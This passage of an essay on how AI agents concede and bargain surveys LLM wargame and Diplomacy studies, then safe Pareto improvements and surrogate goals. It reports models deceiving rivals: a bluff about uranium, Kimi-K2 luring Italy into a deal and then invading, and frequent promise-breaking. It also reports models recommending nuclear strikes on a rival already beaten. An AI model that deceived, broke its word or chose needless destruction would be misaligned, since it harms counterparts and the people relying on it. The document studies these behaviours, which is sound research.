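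*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) reports 54 matches among 15 models, most of them newer than Payne's, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models accepted 3 of 59 ultimatums, 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefires.

Many of these refusals may have been sensible. Ignoring draws, a model with a chance *p* of winning expects 3*p* points from playing on, so accepting an ultimatum is the better choice only if *p* is below one in six, and accepting a peace offer only if *p* is below one in three. A model could rarely judge its chances that well, because it couldn't see its rival's uranium stock and got no warning of a launch. There was no penalty for sending an ultimatum, and losing models made threats or boasts in their last messages about as often as winning ones (28 and 27 per cent), so a threat didn't indicate that the sender was ahead. Accepting a ceasefire was dangerous because it stopped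 the tanks but not the bomb.

The one peace agreement followed a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, when it had 24. GLM 5.2 had only 11 and couldn't reach its rival's launch silo in time, so it accepted the draw.

Accepting an ultimatum or peace offer ends the match, so these concessions were safe, but they are not evidence of how the winner would have behaved afterwards. The board game Diplomacy is more informative because play continues after a concession. Its seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiate in private, and make non-binding promises.

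*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes two games played by the model Kimi-K2, which won the first and lost the second. Playing France, it ordered Italy, run by a weaker model, to pull its armies back, and offered in return to move a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied fully. Less than two game years later, Kimi-K2 used the army in Tuscany to invade. The agreement had put that army within reach of Rome, so by complying Italy had made itself easier to attack.

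In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's o3, which played Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 gave in, although it could have defended itself. Russia took the city and then advanced on Ankara. Near the end, o3 asked Turkey to disband its last fleet in return for an "honourable exit" and a promise not to pester it in future games. Kimi-K2 agreed and volunteered intelligence about Italy.

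A language model had conceded repeatedly, down to its last unit, months before Payne published his result. But these are two hand-picked cases, and every player was prompted to expand aggressively, which made betrayal more likely. Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models kept their promises over eight games each, using another model as the judge. The models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises. They generally kept defensive promises, such as non-aggression pacts, more often, but Kimi-K2 still broke 49 per cent of these. If Kimi-K2 breaks promises to a beaten rival about as often as its others, a player that gives up a city for its promise of peace has roughly an even chance of being betrayed.

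### Striking a rival that has already lost

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether nine models would destroy a rival that no longer posed any threat. Each model advised a country in the last round of a game. The country controlled 55 per cent of a resource and its rival 10 per cent. Only the country had nuclear weapons, and it was going to win without using them, but the models could still recommend a launch that would wipe out the rival.

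In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended the launch in 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 40 per cent of the time, Gemini Pro 3.1 53 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 and three other models every time. GPT-5.2 had been the most restrained of Payne's models when there was no deadline, but this scenario was a final round.

The rival hadn't surrendered, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would give quarter. The prompt also said that the models' leaders expected them to win, presented the scenario as an academic game and never mentioned civilians. Launching removed the last trace of risk without losing any points. The decision to spare the rival could easily change. Claude Sonnet never launched when Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese. Its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent when Touchent instructed it to do all its reasoning in English. It launched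 less often when it brought up morality unprompted in its reasoning. In the original English runs, it launched in 1 of 13 such cases and in 11 of the other 17.

### Programs built to resign

Go programs, by contrast, routinely resign. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo resigned the one game it lost to the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself. To save computing time, it resigned whenever its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold.

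To make sure the program wasn't resigning too early, the designers switched resignation off in a tenth of the games and played those to the end. They then set the threshold, the estimated chance of winning below which the program resigns, so that it could have won fewer than 5 per cent of the games it would have resigned. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and the estimate falls below it in 200 of the test games. If the side that would have resigned wins 16 of them, the error rate is 8 per cent and the threshold is too high. If a threshold of 5 per cent gives 6 wins in 190 games, the error rate is about 3 per cent, which is acceptable.

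Resigning is safe in Go because the rules are fixed and a resignation counts the same as any other loss. The winner can't take anything more afterwards, and the next game starts with an empty board. Still, a program gains nothing by resigning. AlphaGo Zero resigned because its designers added a rule that made it do so.

Surrender in Payne's game was about as safe as resignation in Go, since it ended the game at once. The models had no rule for when to surrender, and the prompts gave them many reasons not to. Using such a rule well would also have required better forecasts. In one deadline game, Claude led by 3.98 points with a turn to go, judged itself close to total victory, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike. A rule to resign when nearly four points behind would have made GPT-5.2 give up a game it won, and would have done the same to the winning side in Claude's game against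 itself.

Designers could set a resignation threshold for language models in the same way, by playing thousands of games to the end and counting how often the losing side recovers. That would work for a game that ends when somebody resigns, but Diplomacy continues after a player concedes, so designers would also have to record what the winner did next.

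## Making concession safe between AI agents

A program that resigns at Go loses only that game. Agents that bid, negotiate or book resources for people can rarely limit their losses this way, because they may meet the same rivals again and the winner can demand further concessions.

Suppose two research teams share a computing cluster, and each has an AI agent that books machine time. Both teams want the whole weekend. Either agent can flood the queue with jobs, but if both do, the scheduler jams and neither team gets much done. To concede, one agent would cancel its weekend jobs and submit no more until Monday. The winner would then have to leave the loser's other bookings alone and delete any jobs it had submitted only to block the loser. It would also have to not claim the next weekend just because the loser had given up this one.

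In a price negotiation, conceding means accepting a worse price, and the winner must not reopen the deal afterward. Auctions need more care, because two bidders who agree that one will drop out may be colluding illegally against the seller.

### What a safe concession needs

Both agents have to recognise the same act as conceding. "We could perhaps step back this weekend" might be a concession, an opening offer or a way to stall. A fixed message that states what the agent is giving up, and until when, would be clearer. The argument for such a message is mostly by analogy with raised hands and resignation in board games. GPT-5.2 also showed what can go wrong without such a message when it repeatedly gave up ground in Payne's simulated nuclear crises but never signalled it.

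The agent also needs authority to concede. If the losing team's leader can cancel the concession on Saturday morning, the winner has little reason to delete its blocking jobs on Friday night. This requirement also comes from war, where a surrender achieves nothing if the army ignores whoever signed it. A user could authorise an agent to concede up to one weekend a month, for example, but should keep that limit secret, because a rival that learned it would demand the full amount.

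Some theory addresses how the loser could check that the winner has stopped. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that players can check by watching the game, including promises not to use certain moves. On the cluster, the job log would reveal most violations, but not jobs that the winner submitted through a colleague's account.

Limits on what the winner may take afterwards matter most when conceding weakens the loser. In the Diplomacy game it won, Kimi-K2 attacked Italy with an army that Italy had let it move closer. Handing over an administrator password also leaves a team weaker afterwards, while giving up a weekend does not. Agents should therefore prefer concessions that don't help the winner make its next demand. Where that is impossible, a third party has to enforce a limit on the winner. Support for this comes from formal models of war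 and a few games between language models.

Finally, a winner needs a reason to keep its word, and a public record of its conduct can provide one. Suppose breaking the terms would bring a one-time gain of 3, while a clean record is worth 0.5 in every later contest because rivals yield sooner. If each contest has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the winner can expect nine more, worth 4.5 in total, so it keeps its word. At 80 per cent, it can expect only four more, worth 2, so it breaks the terms.

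Research on repeated games supports this reasoning, but Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the longer two sides expect an agreement to last, the more they gain from favourable terms, so they may bargain harder and settle later. The record should also follow the agent's owner, since anyone can start a new agent with a clean history. It should show which winners kept their terms but not who conceded, or rivals would know whom to pick on.

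### Safe Pareto improvements

Even with good rules for conceding, both agents will sometimes refuse to yield. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for ways to make such clashes less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this is certain no matter how the players would have played the original game.

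In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both commissions send an army to demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one commission does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1. The countries can't predict what their commissions will choose.

The countries can instead order their commissions to keep the armies at home, send only a leader to make any demand, and treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions then act on the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But where they would have started a war, two leaders now argue in the desert, an outcome actually worth 1 to each country. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in one equilibrium of the game, each country's average payoff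 rises from 0.75 to 1.

Each country has to make its order conditional on the other giving the same order, or it could face an army without having one of its own. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or who would have backed down.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions avoid any move that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that receives only the payoffs, but less so for language models, which also respond to wording. In Touchent's experiment, for instance, translating the prompt changed how often Claude Sonnet recommended a nuclear strike.

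### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Tobias Baumann introduced the term in 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could have designed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of making Bob leave. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

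Alice needs some reason to switch to the harmless threat. Bob's agent could give in to it slightly more readily than to a harmful one, but that would weaken Bob's bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines this drawback.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals in language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which they believe was the first experiment on such goals. They used 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In a matching version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers asked each model about each version 20 times and checked whether it gave in equally often to both.

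Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats the way it had answered ordinary ones worked best. A method that used three separate prompts came a close second and had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The model first checked for a money-burning threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version. Because the last prompt didn't mention burning money, the model couldn't discount the threat as harmless.

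The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The experiment also had no second agent making the threats, so it can't show whether a real threatener would switch to burning money.

### When a milder clash makes things worse

If clashes become less costly, agents may clash more often, as insured drivers may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard.

On the cluster, suppose each team gets −10 if both agents demand the weekend. If only one demands it, that agent's team gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the machines and each team gets 2. Let *p* be the chance that the rival demands. Demanding is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* on average, and yielding is worth 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/6. In the game's mixed equilibrium, both agents therefore demand one time in six, and each team averages 1.67. Neither agent can do better by changing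 only its own behaviour.

Now suppose the managers improve the scheduler so that each team loses only 2 in a clash. The same calculation gives *p* = 1/2, and each team's average falls to 1. The teams benefit from the improvement only if their agents keep acting as though each team would lose 10.

| Real cost of a clash | Cost the agents act on | How often each demands | How often they clash | Average payoff |
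|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 1.89 |

The objection is weaker in two situations. First, the game also has equilibria in which one agent always demands and the other always yields, and in those a milder clash changes nothing. Second, moral hazard does no harm if the clash becomes mild enough. If the managers settled every double demand by tossing a coin for the weekend, both agents would always demand it, but each team would average 2. But softening the clash only partway is dangerous. If a clash carried no penalty, for instance, both agents would always demand the weekend and both teams would get nothing. A coin toss also doesn't help if one side is strong enough to expect more than half.

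### Why restraint is hard to guarantee

Restraint leaves an agent open to cheating. If each agent loses 2 in a clash, an agent that always demands averages 3 against a rival that demands only one time in six, while the rival averages −0.33.

Each side therefore needs evidence of the other's restraint, which means behaving as it would have if clashes were still damaging. The job log records what an agent demanded, but not what it would have demanded under the old scheduler.

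DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two possible tests of an agent's demands. An agent passes the first if it demands what it would have demanded had its rival refused to take part in the safer arrangement. It passes the second if it demands what it would have demanded had it known about that refusal before setting its demands. An agent that asks for 60 per cent whatever its rival does passes the first test. It fails the second if it would have asked for only 50 per cent had it expected a refusal, because it is asking for more on the expectation that a clash would be mild. Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to pass both tests.

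Surrogate goals might be easier to verify, because a rival would have to check only that the agent really has the new goal and that its user has left the bargaining to it. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question. The timing probably matters, because if the user sets the demands before handing over the bargaining, they are chosen by someone the threats can't hurt.

### Keeping the clash costly

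Another way to prevent moral hazard is to make clashes non-destructive but keep them just as bad for the agents. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, using the cluster game with 1 added to every payoff.

In the cluster example, the teams agree that if both agents demand the weekend, they will share it and pay an outsider 24, the value a jam would have destroyed. Each team gets 2 from sharing and pays 12, so it still ends up at −10, and its agent has as much reason as before to avoid a clash. The teams sell the outsider the right to this payment before the agents choose. A buyer who expects a clash one time in 36 should pay up to 24/36, or 0.67. The teams split the money, which raises each team's average from 1.67 to 2. The scheme works only if the teams can afford the payment, the buyer can't provoke a clash,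 and the sale price doesn't influence the agents.

A second scheme looks more like negotiated surrender. One player can concede completely, which gives the winner 3 more than an ordinary retreat would and leaves the loser 1 worse off. No player would do this without compensation, but if the winner transfers 3 to the loser in return, the winner does as well as with an ordinary retreat and the loser does better. Because yielding now has a higher payoff, the players can also reduce the loss from a clash from 9 to 2 without becoming more aggressive, and each still demands one time in six.

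Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several types of improvement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use.

### Does quarter work the same way?

Quarter partly resembles a safe Pareto improvement, since it replaces death with captivity and still leaves the victor holding the ground. But a safe Pareto improvement is supposed to leave bargaining behaviour unchanged, while armies value quarter largely because it makes enemies give up sooner. Quarter may also leave a government worse off if it wants its soldiers to fight to the death.

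Quarter mainly improves the outcome for those who yield, which makes clashes rarer. If the payoff for yielding to a demand in the cluster game were 1 instead of 0, and the payoff for a clash stayed at −10, each agent would demand 2 times in 13 instead of 1 in 6, and the average payoff would rise from 1.67 to 1.85.

Moral hazard returns when quarter also covers people who fight until the last moment. The old custom of denying quarter to garrisons that forced an assault discouraged resistance. Modern law protects even a machine-gunner who waits to surrender until the enemy reaches him. This may encourage resistance, but the law protects him anyway because his life matters. Software agents have no comparable claim, so a protocol for them could give worse terms to an agent that concedes late.

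DiGiovanni suggests two other historical precedents. In single combat, two champions fought in place of their armies. In "counting coup", warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

### Conditional commitments and enforcement

Agents could make promises that depend on each other's promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give its agent the instruction "If the opponent's instruction is equal to this instruction, Cooperate; otherwise Defect." If both do this, neither gains by changing its own instruction. This works only if each agent can read the other's instruction and be sure the other will follow it. Reading a language model's prompt isn't enough, because training also shapes the model's behaviour.

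Similar programs could help agents avoid destructive clashes. Each agent bargains as it normally would. If they fail to agree, each proposes a milder outcome than fighting, such as obeying the result of a simulated war, and they adopt it if their proposals match. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to use such a program. One condition is that the agent doesn't expect rivals who refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. This condition may not hold, and an agent might also refuse in order to look tough.

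Commitments can cause clashes too. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of the same thing before either knows the other has done so. If an agent instead promises to back down whenever demands conflict, its rivals have a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend hasty, irreversible commitments of this kind.

A third party can simplify much of this. The cluster's managers could read both agents' instructions, cancel bookings that break the terms and hold a deposit from the winner. If cheating gains the winner 3 and the managers catch three cheats in four, a deposit of more than 4 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Support for deposits comes more from simple incentives and ordinary commercial practice than from experiments with AI agents. The enforcer also needs the right incentives, since a platform that charged a fee for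 every bid would profit from bidding wars.

### Agents that are known to concede

Once rivals learn that an agent always yields, they will always demand, and the agent will get 0 every time. It can prevent this by sometimes demanding, as long as its rival can't predict when. In the original cluster game, demanding one time in five would be enough to make yielding the rival's better choice. If a clash meant losing only 2, the agent would have to demand more than half the time. Making clashes milder therefore also makes it easier to exploit agents that tend to concede.

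Language models may be vulnerable to cruder tricks. In early trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the victim suspends an advertising campaign. The researchers had to instruct the models not to give in to such threats before they could test surrogate goals. An agent with this weakness would lose to anyone willing to invent threats, even if the rules protected it well after it conceded.

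Under one proposed safeguard, an agent accepts a milder outcome after a clash only if the rival gets no more than it would have got by yielding, so the rival gains nothing by clashing. This isn't enough in the cluster game, because a clash could still leave agents no worse off than yielding, and agents with nothing to lose would always demand. They would still need restraint or an enforcer.

An agent can much more safely be flexible about which safe improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest it could accept whichever one its rival prefers, provided that no further safe improvement on it is possible. In many bargaining games, every such option removes the destructive clash, so the agent gains even from the one its rival prefers.
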